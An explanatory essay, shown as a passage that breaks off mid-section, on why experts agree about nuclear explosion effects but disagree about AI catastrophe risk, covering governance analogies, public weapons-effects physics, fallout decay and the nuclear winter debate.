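# Agreement on nuclear weapons effects, disagreement over AI danger, and the prospects for treaties

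## What does the contrast between nuclear and AI danger claim?

The United States used two nuclear weapons against Japanese cities in August 1945. Over the next quarter-century, governments that deeply distrusted one another built institutions and treaties to govern the technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, was founded in 1957, and a partial ban on nuclear tests followed in 1963. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. President Kennedy had predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, counts only ten that have ever made or acquired them, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal.

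In 2023 leading machine-learning scientists signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, both proposed an international agency for AI on the model of the IAEA. Critics replied that the two technologies are too different. They mostly object that AI is software, has a vast range of ordinary uses, and is built mostly by private companies. Another objection is that people understood what a nuclear bomb would do, while experts still argue about whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all.

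### The argument in four steps

Written out in full, the objection about knowledge is a prediction about treaties.

1. Experts knew what a nuclear explosion does, and rival governments accepted much the same figures.
2. That shared knowledge helped the rivals bargain after a shock, because neither side had to convince the other that the weapon was dangerous.
3. Experts do not agree on how dangerous AI is. Their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe run from near zero to near certainty.
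4. An AI shock is therefore less likely than a nuclear one to end in a treaty.

A shock is a sudden event, such as an accident, an attack or a near-war, that makes a danger visible to governments and the public. An agreement is any undertaking between states to limit or coordinate what they do, and a treaty is an agreement that binds them in law. Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that the others comply. The IAEA does this under the NPT. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) explains that the agency's inspectors visit sites and weigh the evidence, but the agency cannot punish a state and can only make recommendations to the UN Security Council and to member governments.

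Of the four claims, the argument depends most on the one about bargaining. Governments could have known the effects of the bomb before they signed treaties without that knowledge having caused the treaties. If they negotiated out of fear, or because a treaty suited both sides, or because each could check the other's compliance, then disagreement among AI experts would be no special obstacle. The prediction would not follow even if the argument's claims about nuclear physics and AI forecasts were all true.

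### Who makes it, and in what form

Writers on AI governance rarely lay out the whole chain of reasoning. They assert parts of it, usually within a longer argument against borrowing nuclear institutions.

Afina and Lewis (2023) state the contrast most bluntly in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a short comment for Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute. They say the nuclear danger was "known, quantifiable" from early on. They name deep fear of nuclear war as a key motive for founding the IAEA and for the NPT, and knowledge matters in their account because it confirmed that fear. For AI, they find "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential and catastrophic risk. They do point to growing evidence that AI harms ethnic minorities and people in developing countries, and they complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from these harms. The comment dates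 from June 2023, so its assessment of the evidence predates the AI incidents of 2026.

Vermeer comes closest to the full argument. He compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and of these he rates the security risks of nuclear technology as very high and says they are risks "on which all agree". Analysts could describe a realistic war in which states fired hundreds or thousands of warheads, destroyed each other and caused a nuclear winter, a global cooling that would threaten civilisation. He writes that scenarios of AI catastrophe lack "the same detail, rigor" and clear use to policymakers. He argues that consensus on the need to avoid certain dangers may be the strongest motive for competitors and even adversaries to devise common rules, and he thinks speculative or ambiguous risks are unlikely to produce that consensus.

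Vermeer's best evidence comes from biology. In the 1970s, researchers voluntarily paused experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) until they had agreed on safety guidelines, and the Soviet delegation joined the consensus. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause in AI development, but people in the field, including many who had written or signed the letter, promptly ignored it. Vermeer concludes that a moratorium on AI is unlikely to succeed while experts disagree about which risks it should address.

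The biological case supports a weaker claim than the four steps need, though. Vermeer himself describes it as successful governance in the face of uncertain risks. The researchers agreed that the danger was real and worth a pause, but they had no equivalent of a table of blast radii to agree on. They were also a small scientific community considering a narrow technical question, not two rival governments negotiating over a strategic technology. If the case applies to AI at all, agreement that a danger exists may be enough to start with, even if agreement on its size comes later or not at all.

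### Did calculation or experience produce the consensus?

The legal scholar Chesterman (2021) attributes the gap to the lack of a disaster caused by AI, and expert consensus plays little part in his explanation. His working paper on AI and international law proposes an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA and explains why it would be hard to create. He writes that the "biggest difference" from the 1950s is that when President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations what became the IAEA, people were still living with the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In his view, there is no "comparably visceral evidence" of AI's destructive power.

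Several others tend toward the same view. Wasil reports the view that states needed "consensus around the credibility and definition of a global challenge" before they could form the IAEA, and he credits the wartime use of the bomb with making the risk clear and salient. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists catastrophic risk among the things that nuclear weapons and AI have in common. The difference it records is that AI has not yet caused mass deaths. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they hope that policymakers will regulate AI without a similar catastrophe.

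The prediction about treaties depends heavily on whether calculation or experience produced the nuclear consensus. If calculation did, an AI shock would arrive while experts still disagreed, and governments might interpret the same event in opposite ways. If experience did, an AI shock could itself supply the experience that is missing. Vermeer writes that a call for a moratorium might have a different outcome if an incident made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risks from AI, but he thinks success might still depend on trusted organisations that could turn the alarm into common guidelines.

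Chesterman goes further. He doubts that a state would volunteer that it had lost control of an AI system, and notes that Moscow was not forthcoming about the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986. Yet within months of that accident, states adopted a convention that obliges them to report nuclear accidents with possible effects across borders. He expects similar duties for AI to follow soon after the first true AI emergency, if states have not already accepted them. This prediction directly contradicts the fourth step, but it is modest, because a duty to report accidents restricts a government far less than a limit on what it may build.

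### Verification as a rival explanation

Disagreement about the danger is only one of the obstacles these writers see, and often not the main one. Afina and Lewis put more weight on the fact that a bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whose signatures are so distinctive that routine inspections can detect tiny traces. AI requires no material that inspectors could detect in this way. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) mentions a "unique global consensus on nuclear dangers" in passing, but argues mainly that suppliers of nuclear material could shut others out. Advanced computer chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, and reports of large-scale smuggling to China suggest that they are harder to control.

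A failure to reach a treaty after an AI shock could have at least two causes. Governments might disagree about the danger, or they might agree about it but refuse to sign because they could not check each other's compliance. These causes are hard to tell apart using the nuclear record, because agreement about the danger and the means to verify largely arrived together. The difficulty of verifying an AI treaty is also disputed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Baker (2023), who thinks verification could become no harder than what nuclear inspectors have handled before, provided that inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in time.

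### Hatz's review and her reply

Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for works that use nuclear history to discuss AI governance, and reviewed the 43 that met her criteria. The differences between nuclear weapons and AI that recur in these works include AI's intangible software, its rapid progress, the dominance of private industry, the difficulty of monitoring, and the lack of a global consensus on AI risk comparable to the one after Hiroshima.

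This confirms that the contrast is familiar among scholars, but it is weaker evidence that the contrast is correct. Hatz cites three works in particular for the missing consensus on risk, including Chesterman's and Wasil's. Chesterman's point, in his working paper, is more about visceral evidence than expert opinion. A literature review also reports what scholars assert about 1945 and its aftermath without testing it.

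Hatz does not accept that such differences make the comparison useless. An analogy can teach through its differences, she argues, and finding out that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is a lesson in itself. She gives examples of what the nuclear case offers apart from a template:

- It provides concepts that people can rework. Some strategists have adapted mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack and survive, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to attack the infrastructure behind it.
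- It provides warnings. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it because it looked like a way to lock in American dominance. An AI treaty that froze one country's lead would invite the same answer.
- It widens the range of ideas that people take seriously, because governments once seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body.

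Her reply is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't refute the four-step argument. One can learn a lot from a difference and still conclude that it makes a treaty less likely. A stronger objection comes from a RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), which Hatz reports. They argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. They think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean in AI. This consensus is also missing, but it concerns governments' interests and governments would have to reach it. Scientists could settle every technical question about AI without producing it. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* similarly argues that the non-proliferation regime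 consists of the instruments that states were willing to accept, which were not the most foolproof ones.

### Consequence and probability

Another problem with the contrast is what people compare. The danger, or risk, of any event combines its consequence (how bad it would be if it happened) and its probability (how likely it is to happen).

Physicists can use a bomb's energy and the height at which it explodes to calculate its blast radius, the distance within which the pressure wave will knock down a house. The blast radius is a consequence of the explosion, so calculating it doesn't show whether anyone will set the bomb off.

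The figure that people usually quote for AI is of another kind. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. To arrive at one, a forecaster has to judge how likely some dangerous event is, such as people losing control of a powerful system, and also how likely that event is to end in disaster. For a single route to disaster:

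p(doom) = probability of the event × probability of disaster, given the event

A p(doom) estimate multiplies the chance of losing control of AI by the chance that this ends in extinction, so forecasters can report the same figure while disagreeing about both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one forecaster puts the chance of losing control at 50 per cent and the chance that this ends in extinction at 2 per cent, while another puts them at 2 per cent and 50 per cent. Both report a p(doom) of 1 per cent, but they disagree about much of what matters for policy.

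Comparing the agreed blast radius with the disputed p(doom) is therefore a mismatch. P(doom) should be compared with the probability that nuclear war destroys civilisation, which depends on what leaders, officers and warning systems will do and is not in any table of weapons effects. The right comparison for the blast radius is an account of what an AI system with given abilities would do if someone misused it or lost control of it.

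Afina and Lewis call nuclear weapons a known and quantifiable existential *risk*, but the calculations they offer in support, that fewer than 100 weapons would destroy the conditions for human habitation, estimate the consequences of a war and not its probability. Vermeer's comparison holds up better because he assumes that both a nuclear war and an AI disaster happen, and finds the war far easier to describe in detail. This is partly because a bomb does one thing, while the same AI system that helps scientists find new drug compounds could, as Klyman and Piliero observe, help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. There is therefore no single AI event whose effects anyone could tabulate.

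Wasil writes that experts still argue about "if, when, and how" the threats from AI might unfold. "If" and "when" are questions of probability, while an account of the consequences would have to start with "how". Governments have already shown that they can separate probability from consequences. At the first global AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, they recognised the possibility of "serious, even catastrophic harm" from advanced AI without an agreed figure for its likelihood. The declaration obliged them to do very little.

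## What is known about the blast, heat, radiation and fallout of a nuclear explosion?

The effects of a nuclear explosion are understood in detail, and one book covers most of what is known. Samuel Glasstone and Philip Dolan compiled *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (third edition, 1977) for the US Departments of Defense and Energy. It explains the physics of each effect and gives curves for calculating how far that effect reaches. The government sold the book to the public, with a circular slide rule in a pocket at the back.

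To use the curves, a reader mainly needs the weapon's yield and the height of the explosion. Yield is the energy of the explosion, stated as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT and a megaton is a million. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 16 kilotons.

Glasstone and Dolan estimate that a fission bomb exploding in the lower atmosphere releases about half of its energy as blast and 35 per cent as heat and light. The rest is nuclear radiation, with 5 per cent released in the first minute and 10 per cent given off later by the debris. Heat and prompt radiation reach people almost at once. The blast follows seconds later, and fallout comes down over hours or, in some cases, years.

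### Heat and prompt radiation

The surrounding air absorbs X-rays from the exploding weapon and heats up into a fireball, which radiates light and heat. A 1-kiloton explosion releases most of its heat in under half a second, while a 1-megaton explosion takes nearly ten seconds.

The heat spreads out over a sphere that grows with distance, so the amount that falls on each square centimetre of skin is:

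heat received = (share of yield released as heat × yield × fraction that the air lets through) / (4π × distance²)

If the air were perfectly clear, the distance at which people received a given amount of heat would grow as the square root of the yield. A thousandfold rise in yield, from 1 kiloton to 1 megaton, would multiply that distance by about 32. The real figure is lower because haze absorbs some of the heat, and because a large weapon delivers its heat more slowly, which gives the skin time to carry some of it away.

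The heat causes flash burns on the side of the body facing the fireball. A first-degree burn resembles bad sunburn, a second-degree burn blisters, and a third-degree burn destroys the full thickness of the skin. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study that the US Congress requested, notes that the heat can burn people and ignite materials kilometres away, but that anything opaque can block it. In 1945, even clothing affected how people were burned. Dark cloth absorbed more heat than light cloth, and some survivors had burns in the pattern of their kimonos.

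Prompt radiation consists of the gamma rays and neutrons that the explosion emits in its first minute. They damage cells, especially in the bone marrow and the lining of the gut. Doctors measure the dose in grays, where one gray is one joule of energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. Without treatment, a dose of about 4.5 grays over a short time kills roughly half of the people who receive it, usually within weeks and often through infection or bleeding.

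This radiation thins out with distance as heat does, but air also absorbs it far more strongly. Each few hundred metres of air cuts the dose by the same factor again:

dose ∝ yield × e^(−distance / L) / distance²

L is the distance over which absorption alone reduces the dose to about 37 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that L is 300 metres and that a 1-kiloton weapon delivers a dangerous dose at 800 metres. The formula then gives the same dose from a 1-megaton weapon at about 2.25 kilometres, less than three times the distance for a thousand times the energy. In real large explosions the radiation reaches somewhat farther, because the blast thins the air through which the later gamma rays travel, but extra yield still extends the reach of prompt radiation much less than that of heat.

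### Blast

The expanding fireball pushes the air outwards in a steep wall of pressure called the shock front. Overpressure is the amount by which the air pressure exceeds ordinary atmospheric pressure, 14.7 pounds per square inch (psi). A strong wind follows the front. Where the peak overpressure is 5 psi, Glasstone and Dolan give a wind speed of about 160 miles an hour (260 kilometres an hour).

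Five psi is a common benchmark because it destroys ordinary houses. American engineers built two-storey wooden houses at the Nevada test site for a nuclear test in 1953. The house that received about 5 psi collapsed, while the one that received 1.7 psi was badly damaged but stayed standing. Human bodies withstand steady pressure better than houses do. Eardrums can burst at about 5 psi, but lung damage starts at around 12 psi and deaths from the pressure itself at around 40. Most blast casualties therefore come from collapsing buildings, flying glass and debris, and winds that throw people against hard surfaces.

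The rule for how far a given overpressure reaches follows from what pressure is. Pressure is energy per unit of volume, and the volume of air that the explosion fills grows with the cube of the distance. The overpressure at any point therefore depends on yield divided by distance cubed. To keep the overpressure the same while the yield rises, the distance has to grow as the cube root of the yield:

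distance₂ / distance₁ = (yield₂ / yield₁)^(1/3)

The distance at which a nuclear explosion produces a given overpressure grows with the cube root of its yield. A 1-megaton weapon has a thousand times the yield of a 1-kiloton weapon, so a given overpressure reaches ten times as far and covers a hundred times the area. Glasstone and Dolan's curves put the 5-psi distance at roughly 0.7 kilometres for a 1-kiloton weapon and 7 kilometres for a 1-megaton weapon, if each explodes at the height that carries this pressure furthest. The areas are about 1.5 and 150 square kilometres.

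The blast reaches farthest when the weapon explodes some way above the ground. The shock wave reflects off the surface, catches up with the part still travelling outwards, and merges with it into a single stronger front. A 1-megaton weapon that explodes on the ground loses this advantage, and its blast produces an overpressure of 5 psi only out to a little over 4 kilometres.

The cube-root rule also means that bigger weapons expose less area to a given blast pressure per kiloton. Ten 100-kiloton weapons release as much energy as one 1-megaton weapon, but they subject about twice the area to 5 psi if their circles do not overlap.

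These three rules explain why the effects of small and large weapons differ. At 1 kiloton, serious burns, collapsing houses and a dangerous dose of prompt radiation all extend to about 700 or 800 metres. At 1 megaton, the 5-psi distance is ten times as great, and in clear weather burns reach even further because their range grows faster than the cube root of the yield. Prompt radiation reaches only two or three kilometres, where blast and heat would already have killed most people in the open, so it matters most for small weapons.

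### Fallout

Fission splits uranium or plutonium into some 300 kinds of radioactive atom. Where and when these come down depends mainly on whether the fireball touches the ground. In a ground burst, the fireball vaporises soil and buildings and draws the material up into the cloud. The radioactive atoms condense with it into relatively heavy particles, which soon fall back to earth. In an air burst, the fireball does not touch the ground, and the particles are much finer. They can stay aloft for weeks or years, losing most of their radioactivity before they come down thinly across much of the world.

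According to the National Academies, a surface or low burst produces highly radioactive local fallout within 24 hours, and the smaller particles produce longer-lasting global fallout. They also note that the burst heights that spread damaging blast over the largest area tend to produce the least fallout. An attacker who wants to flatten a city would choose a height that spares areas downwind the worst of the fallout, but destroying a buried bunker or a missile silo would mean exploding the weapon on the ground and contaminating a large area.

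Once fallout has landed, its radiation fades in a predictable way. Each kind of atom decays at its own rate, and the short-lived ones disappear first, so the mixture decays quickly at the start and then more and more slowly. Glasstone and Dolan describe the mixture with a simple formula:

dose rate at time t = dose rate at 1 hour × t^(−1.2), with t in hours after the explosion

Seven to the power 1.2 is a little over 10. The dose rate therefore falls about tenfold for each sevenfold increase in time. Starting from 1,000 units an hour, the rule gives these values:

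| Time after the explosion | Dose rate (units an hour) | Total dose since the first hour (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 0 |
| 7 hours | 100 | about 1,600 |
| 49 hours (two days) | 10 | about 2,700 |
| 343 hours (two weeks) | 1 | about 3,400 |

The last column is the dose rate added up over time. If the formula held for ever, the total would approach 5,000 units. A person in the open would receive more than half of that, about 2,700 units, in the first two days, which is why people are advised to shelter at once and stay there. A basement that blocks nine-tenths of the radiation would cut the two-day dose to 270 units. If the units are roentgens, a hundred of which correspond to a dose of about one gray, 2,700 is several times a fatal dose, while most people would survive 270, though many would fall ill.

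Glasstone and Dolan treat the rule as accurate to within about 25 per cent for the first two weeks, and to within a factor of two for about six months. It applies only after fallout has stopped arriving. It describes how the radiation at a place fades, but not how much fallout lands there.

Fallout is dangerous mainly because particles on the ground give off gamma rays, which cause the same sickness as prompt radiation. Particles that settle on bare skin can burn it, and people can take in radioactive iodine and other radioactive substances through food, water and milk.

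### Why rival governments could accept the same figures

Much of the physics was open to anyone who could do the calculation. Conservation of mass, momentum and energy governs a shock wave in air, and these laws are the same in Moscow and Nevada. During the 1940s Geoffrey Taylor in Britain, John von Neumann in the United States and Leonid Sedov in the Soviet Union separately worked out how the shock wave from a very intense explosion expands. Leaving out a constant close to one, their result is:

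radius = (energy × time² / air density)^(1/5)

In a 1950 paper, Taylor applied his version of the formula to published photographs of the first nuclear test, in New Mexico in 1945. About 0.025 seconds after the explosion, the shock wave had a radius of about 140 metres. The formula then gives an energy of about 26 kilotons. Taylor's fuller calculation gave about 17, and later official estimates range from 21 to 25. A physicist with no access to secret data could thus estimate the energy to within about a third, using photographs and a formula that a Soviet scientist had also derived.

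Governments needed tests to learn what they could not calculate, such as the pressure at which a brick house collapses or the amount of heat that blisters skin. They carried out more than 500 tests in the atmosphere. The United States and the Soviet Union each conducted over 200 of these, so the Soviet Union did not have to rely on American measurements. Engineers placed pressure gauges, cameras, radiation detectors, animals and whole houses at measured distances to check the scaling rules against explosions of very different sizes.

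The evidence on how nuclear explosions affect people comes from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Life Span Study, which an American commission in Japan began and a joint Japanese-American foundation still runs, has followed about 120,000 people since 1950. Some 94,000 of them were in the two cities at the time of the bombings, and the rest were residents who were away. Interviewers asked survivors where they had been standing and what had shielded them, and physicists used the answers to estimate each person's radiation dose. Researchers then used Japan's family registers to trace nearly every death.

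The study compares people who received high doses with people from the same cities who received little or none. Leukaemia rose first, within a few years of the bombings, and other cancers followed over decades. Ozasa and colleagues (2012) estimated in *Studies of the Mortality of Atomic Bomb Survivors, Report 14* that a dose of one gray at age 30 raised the risk of dying from a solid cancer at age 70 by about 42 per cent. Experts agree that high doses cause cancer but still disagree about the effects of very low doses. The study provides little information about deaths in the first weeks because it covers only people who were still alive in 1950.

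Even the agreed numbers have changed over time. In the 1980s, physicists found that their earlier estimates of the neutron dose at Hiroshima were about ten times too high. They also raised their estimate of the bomb's yield, from 12.5 kilotons in the 1965 calculations to 16 kilotons in the 2002 ones. The change in yield had little effect on the blast distances, which are proportional to the cube root of the yield. A 28 per cent increase in yield extends them by only about 9 per cent, and doubling the yield extends them by 26 per cent.

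An underrated reason rivals could agree on blast is that quite different estimates of a weapon's power give nearly the same damage radius. P(doom) is more sensitive to differences in its inputs. For a single route to disaster, doubling either of the two probabilities behind the estimate doubles the result.

Most public evidence on how closely Soviet and American figures matched comes from manuals. Soviet civil-defence textbooks divided a bombed area into zones by overpressure, with complete destruction above about 7 psi and severe destruction between about 4 and 7. This fits the American finding that 5 psi wrecks an ordinary house. The textbooks also gave the same fallout rule that the Americans used, that the dose rate drops tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion.

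The matching figures may not be fully independent. A Soviet military publisher brought out a Russian translation of an earlier edition of the American handbook in the early 1960s, and textbook writers may have borrowed some figures from it. Even so, borrowing would show that the Soviet government accepted the American figures. It had conducted more than 200 atmospheric tests, so it would have noticed if the American tables were badly wrong, and it had good reason to correct them before teaching them to its civil-defence workers.

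The two governments did quarrel over yields, though neither doubted what an explosion of a given size would do. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of testing above an agreed limit of 150 kilotons. The dispute arose partly because rock at the main Soviet site carries seismic waves more efficiently than rock in Nevada, so an explosion of the same size looked larger from abroad. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an underground explosion at the other's test site. The distance at which blast pressure reaches 5 psi is only 10 per cent greater for a 200-kiloton weapon than for a 150-kiloton one.

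### Weather, terrain and buildings

The curves describe an idealised explosion over flat, open ground. The effects are different in a real city, and Nagasaki is the clearest example. The bomb there had a yield of about 21 kilotons, higher than that of the Hiroshima bomb, but the US Strategic Bombing Survey of 1946 found that it devastated about 1.8 square miles (4.7 square kilometres), compared with about 4.4 square miles (11 square kilometres) at Hiroshima. Hiroshima is flat, while the Nagasaki bomb exploded over a valley and hills protected much of the rest of the city.

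The National Academies list terrain, building materials and weather among the uncertainties in how blast travels. Large buildings can also shield whatever stands behind them. The Academies find that the available models of weapon effects are limited by oversimplified physics and by test data, most of which come from deserts and ocean atolls, and they recommend detailed three-dimensional models for cities. These uncertainties make it hard to predict which buildings in a particular street would survive, but they do not cast doubt on whether a megaton weapon would wreck houses several kilometres away.

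Fallout is much harder to predict than blast because where it lands depends on the wind. Glasstone and Dolan give an idealised pattern for a steady wind of 15 miles an hour. After a 1-megaton ground burst with all its energy from fission, the area of serious contamination is about 200 miles (320 kilometres) long and only about 25 miles (40 kilometres) wide. They define serious contamination here as a dose rate of at least one gray an hour, adjusted to one hour after the explosion. If the wind turns by 30 degrees, most of that strip covers different towns. Real winds also differ in speed and direction at each height, and rain can wash particles out of the cloud and create hot spots. In 1954, fallout from the American Castle Bravo test reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

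Physicists could agree on how fallout decays even though they could not predict whom it would fall on. A government could still plan for fallout, because anyone with a radiation meter can measure the dose rate after an attack and use the decay rule to work out when it will be safe to leave shelter.

### The fires that war planners left out

The largest gap in the official figures was fire damage, which everyone had seen. At Hiroshima, separate fires merged within about twenty minutes into a firestorm, a single mass fire that draws in air from all sides, and it burned out the centre of the city. Lynn Eden, a researcher at Stanford University, wrote *Whole World on Fire* to explain why American planners then ignored fire for more than half a century. According to the Belfer Center's synopsis of the book, US war plans included only blast damage. Mass fire from modern weapons often does more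 damage than blast, and Eden argues that it does so predictably.

Eden's main example is a 300-kiloton weapon that explodes over the Pentagon. Atomic Archive's review of *Whole World on Fire* (2005) gives the area of the resulting mass fire as about 45 to 60 square miles (roughly 115 to 155 square kilometres). The cube-root rule puts the 5-psi distance, within which blast flattens houses, at about 4.7 kilometres for a 300-kiloton weapon exploded at the best height for blast. That distance encloses some 70 square kilometres, so on Eden's figures fire would destroy roughly twice the area that blast would. She concludes that the United States underestimated what its weapons would do, and built far more warheads, and far more destructive ones, than its war plans required.

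Physics Today's review of *Whole World on Fire* is more forgiving towards the planners. The reviewer objects that Eden and her collaborator Theodore Postol did not use the burst heights an Air Force planner would have picked. A planner would have set the weapon off somewhat higher, to get the most from the blast with slightly less heat. He accepts some truth in the charge that the military chose its weapons for blast, but he sees no conspiracy to hide the effects of fire. He writes that nobody had a reliable way to calculate mass fires during the Second World War or the early Cold War, and that such methods appeared only in the 1980s.

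Fire damage is hard to predict because the explosion only starts the fires. According to Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, heat comes through a house's windows and ignites beds and upholstered furniture, which must burn hard for 10 to 20 minutes before the whole room catches fire. The blast wave arrives in the meantime and may put the flames out, but tests of this have given contradictory results. Blast also starts fires by breaking gas lines, furnaces and electrical circuits. The best estimates in the same source are that about 10 per cent of buildings would have a serious fire where the overpressure is 5 psi. Whether those fires die out or merge depends on how close together the buildings are, what they contain and the weather.

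The National Academies reported in 2025 that, after decades of further research, scientists still do not understand well how blast and fire interact, or how rubble burns compared with standing buildings. Modern cities contain different materials from those that burned in the 1940s, and nobody knows how much firefighters could do after an attack. These findings count against Eden's claim that mass fire is predictable, at least if that means predicting the precise area that would burn. But they do not justify leaving fire out of damage estimates, because that assumes fire would do no damage, which Hiroshima had already shown to be wrong.

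The omission qualifies the claim that experts knew what a nuclear explosion does. They understood the blast, heat, prompt radiation and decay of fallout well enough for rivals to use much the same numbers. But the official American figure for the destruction of a city was closer to a minimum, because planners counted only the part they could calculate. The error made nuclear weapons look less destructive than they are and, if Eden is right, helped to justify a larger arsenal.

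## Which parts of the nuclear danger have experts disputed?

The tables of weapons effects describe one explosion at a time, but a war could involve anywhere from one to thousands. The tables do not cover what all the explosions together would do to the rest of the world, or how likely anyone is to start such a war. Scientists have argued over the worldwide consequences since the early 1980s, and nobody has found a way to settle the probability of war.

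Experts disagree about the consequences of nuclear war mainly over its effects on climate, although they also dispute how much harm low radiation doses from worldwide fallout would do. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the Earth's surface, and harvests could then fail even in countries that were not bombed. Nuclear winter is the extreme version of this.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

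To predict the effect on climate, a modeller works through a chain of steps and carries the result of each into the next.

1. **Targets.** A warhead that explodes over a city starts far more fire than one that explodes over a missile silo in open country.
2. **Fuel burned.** This depends on how large an area catches fire, how much wood, plastic and oil it contains, and how much of that burns.
3. **Soot produced.** Soot is the black part of smoke. It matters most because it absorbs sunlight.
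4. **Height reached.** Rain soon washes out soot that stays below about 12 kilometres.
5. **Time aloft.** Above the weather, in the stratosphere, there is almost no rain. Sunlight also heats the soot and the air around it, which lifts it higher, and it can stay up for years.
6. **Cooling.** Less sunlight reaches the ground, so land cools quickly and oceans cool slowly. Rainfall also declines.
7. **Crops.** Cold, frost and drought shorten the growing season or kill the plants.

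The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is a product of several uncertain quantities:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel that burns × soot per tonne burned × share of soot that rises high enough

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fire covers 10 square kilometres and that each square kilometre holds 100,000 tonnes of fuel. Half of the fuel burns, 2 per cent of what burns becomes soot, and half of the soot reaches the stratosphere. One fire then puts 5,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and a hundred fires put in 500,000 tonnes. If all five inputs are too low by a factor of two, the true figure is 16 million tonnes. If all five are too high by the same factor, it is about 16,000 tonnes. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but the estimate would still typically be too high or too low by a factor of nearly five.

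Blast distances are much less sensitive to such errors, because they grow only with the cube root of the yield.

### Nuclear winter and "nuclear autumn"

Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues gave the idea its name in *Nuclear Winter*, a paper published in the journal *Science* in December 1983. Their main case was a 5,000-megaton war, which they estimated would produce about 225 million tonnes of smoke. For wars of several thousand megatons, they calculated that sunlight at the ground could fall to a few per cent of normal and that land temperatures could drop to between −15 and −25 °C. They also suggested that 100 megatons aimed at city centres might be enough to cause months of freezing weather, even in summer.

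The climate model behind these figures was very simple, treating the atmosphere as a single column of air with no winds, no seasons, and no oceans to release stored heat. In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran a coarse three-dimensional model at about the same time and also found severe cooling. This agreement between scientists in rival countries was weaker confirmation than it looked, because the Soviet model was adapted from an American one.

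In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, published *Nuclear Winter Reappraised*. Their three-dimensional model included winds, the warmth of the oceans, and the removal of some of the smoke by rain. It gave summer cooling of roughly 10 to 15 °C over land in the northern middle latitudes, well under half the original model's figure. Thompson and Schneider judged the apocalyptic conclusions of 1983 extremely improbable. People began to call the milder result "nuclear autumn".

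Thompson and Schneider still expected serious damage to agriculture, although the name suggests that the danger had largely gone away. A drop of 10 °C in July would ruin most harvests. Turco's group revised its own figures in 1990. Three-dimensional models gave an average midsummer cooling of 10 to 20 °C over land in the same latitudes for the amount of soot that the group then considered most likely after a full-scale war. The two camps' temperature estimates now overlapped, mostly because both were using better climate models.

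Better climate models could not show how much soot a war would produce. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes a long feud between Sagan and Edward Teller, a nuclear physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Teller argued that there were too many uncertainties for anyone to know whether the climate would cool, though he did not directly deny that it might.

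### Opposite results for the same war

The dispute sharpened when researchers turned to smaller wars. In 2007, Alan Robock of Rutgers University, Brian Toon of the University of Colorado and their colleagues published two studies of a hypothetical war between India and Pakistan. In this scenario, each side exploded fifty 15-kiloton weapons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, over the other's cities. Toon's team estimated the area that would burn by scaling up from Hiroshima, and the fuel in that area from the number of people living there. After allowing for early rain to remove some of the soot, they calculated that about 5 million tonnes would remain. Robock's team put this amount into the upper air of a modern climate model. The simulated world cooled by about 1.25 °C on average and was still about half a degree cooler than normal a decade later.

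In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, modelled the same hundred explosions and concluded, by contrast, that significant global cooling was highly unlikely. They simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the smoke plume in turn, rather than assuming that the soot would rise, and then gave the result to a global climate model. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the Rutgers figure, but nearly all of it stayed low enough for rain to remove.

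| Study of an India–Pakistan war | Weapons | Soot | Average global cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers and Colorado groups, 2007 | 100 of 15 kilotons | About 5 million tonnes, placed in the upper air | About 1.25 °C |
| Los Alamos group, 2018 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 3.7 million tonnes, nearly all of it below about 12 km | None of significance |
| Toon and colleagues, 2019 | 250, of 15 to 100 kilotons | 16 to 36 million tonnes | 2 to 5 °C |

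The most informative part of the Los Alamos paper is a side experiment in which Reisner's team put 5 million tonnes of soot high in their model's atmosphere, as Robock's team had done, and got much the same cooling. The two groups therefore agree about how soot in the upper atmosphere would affect the climate, but disagree about how much would get there.

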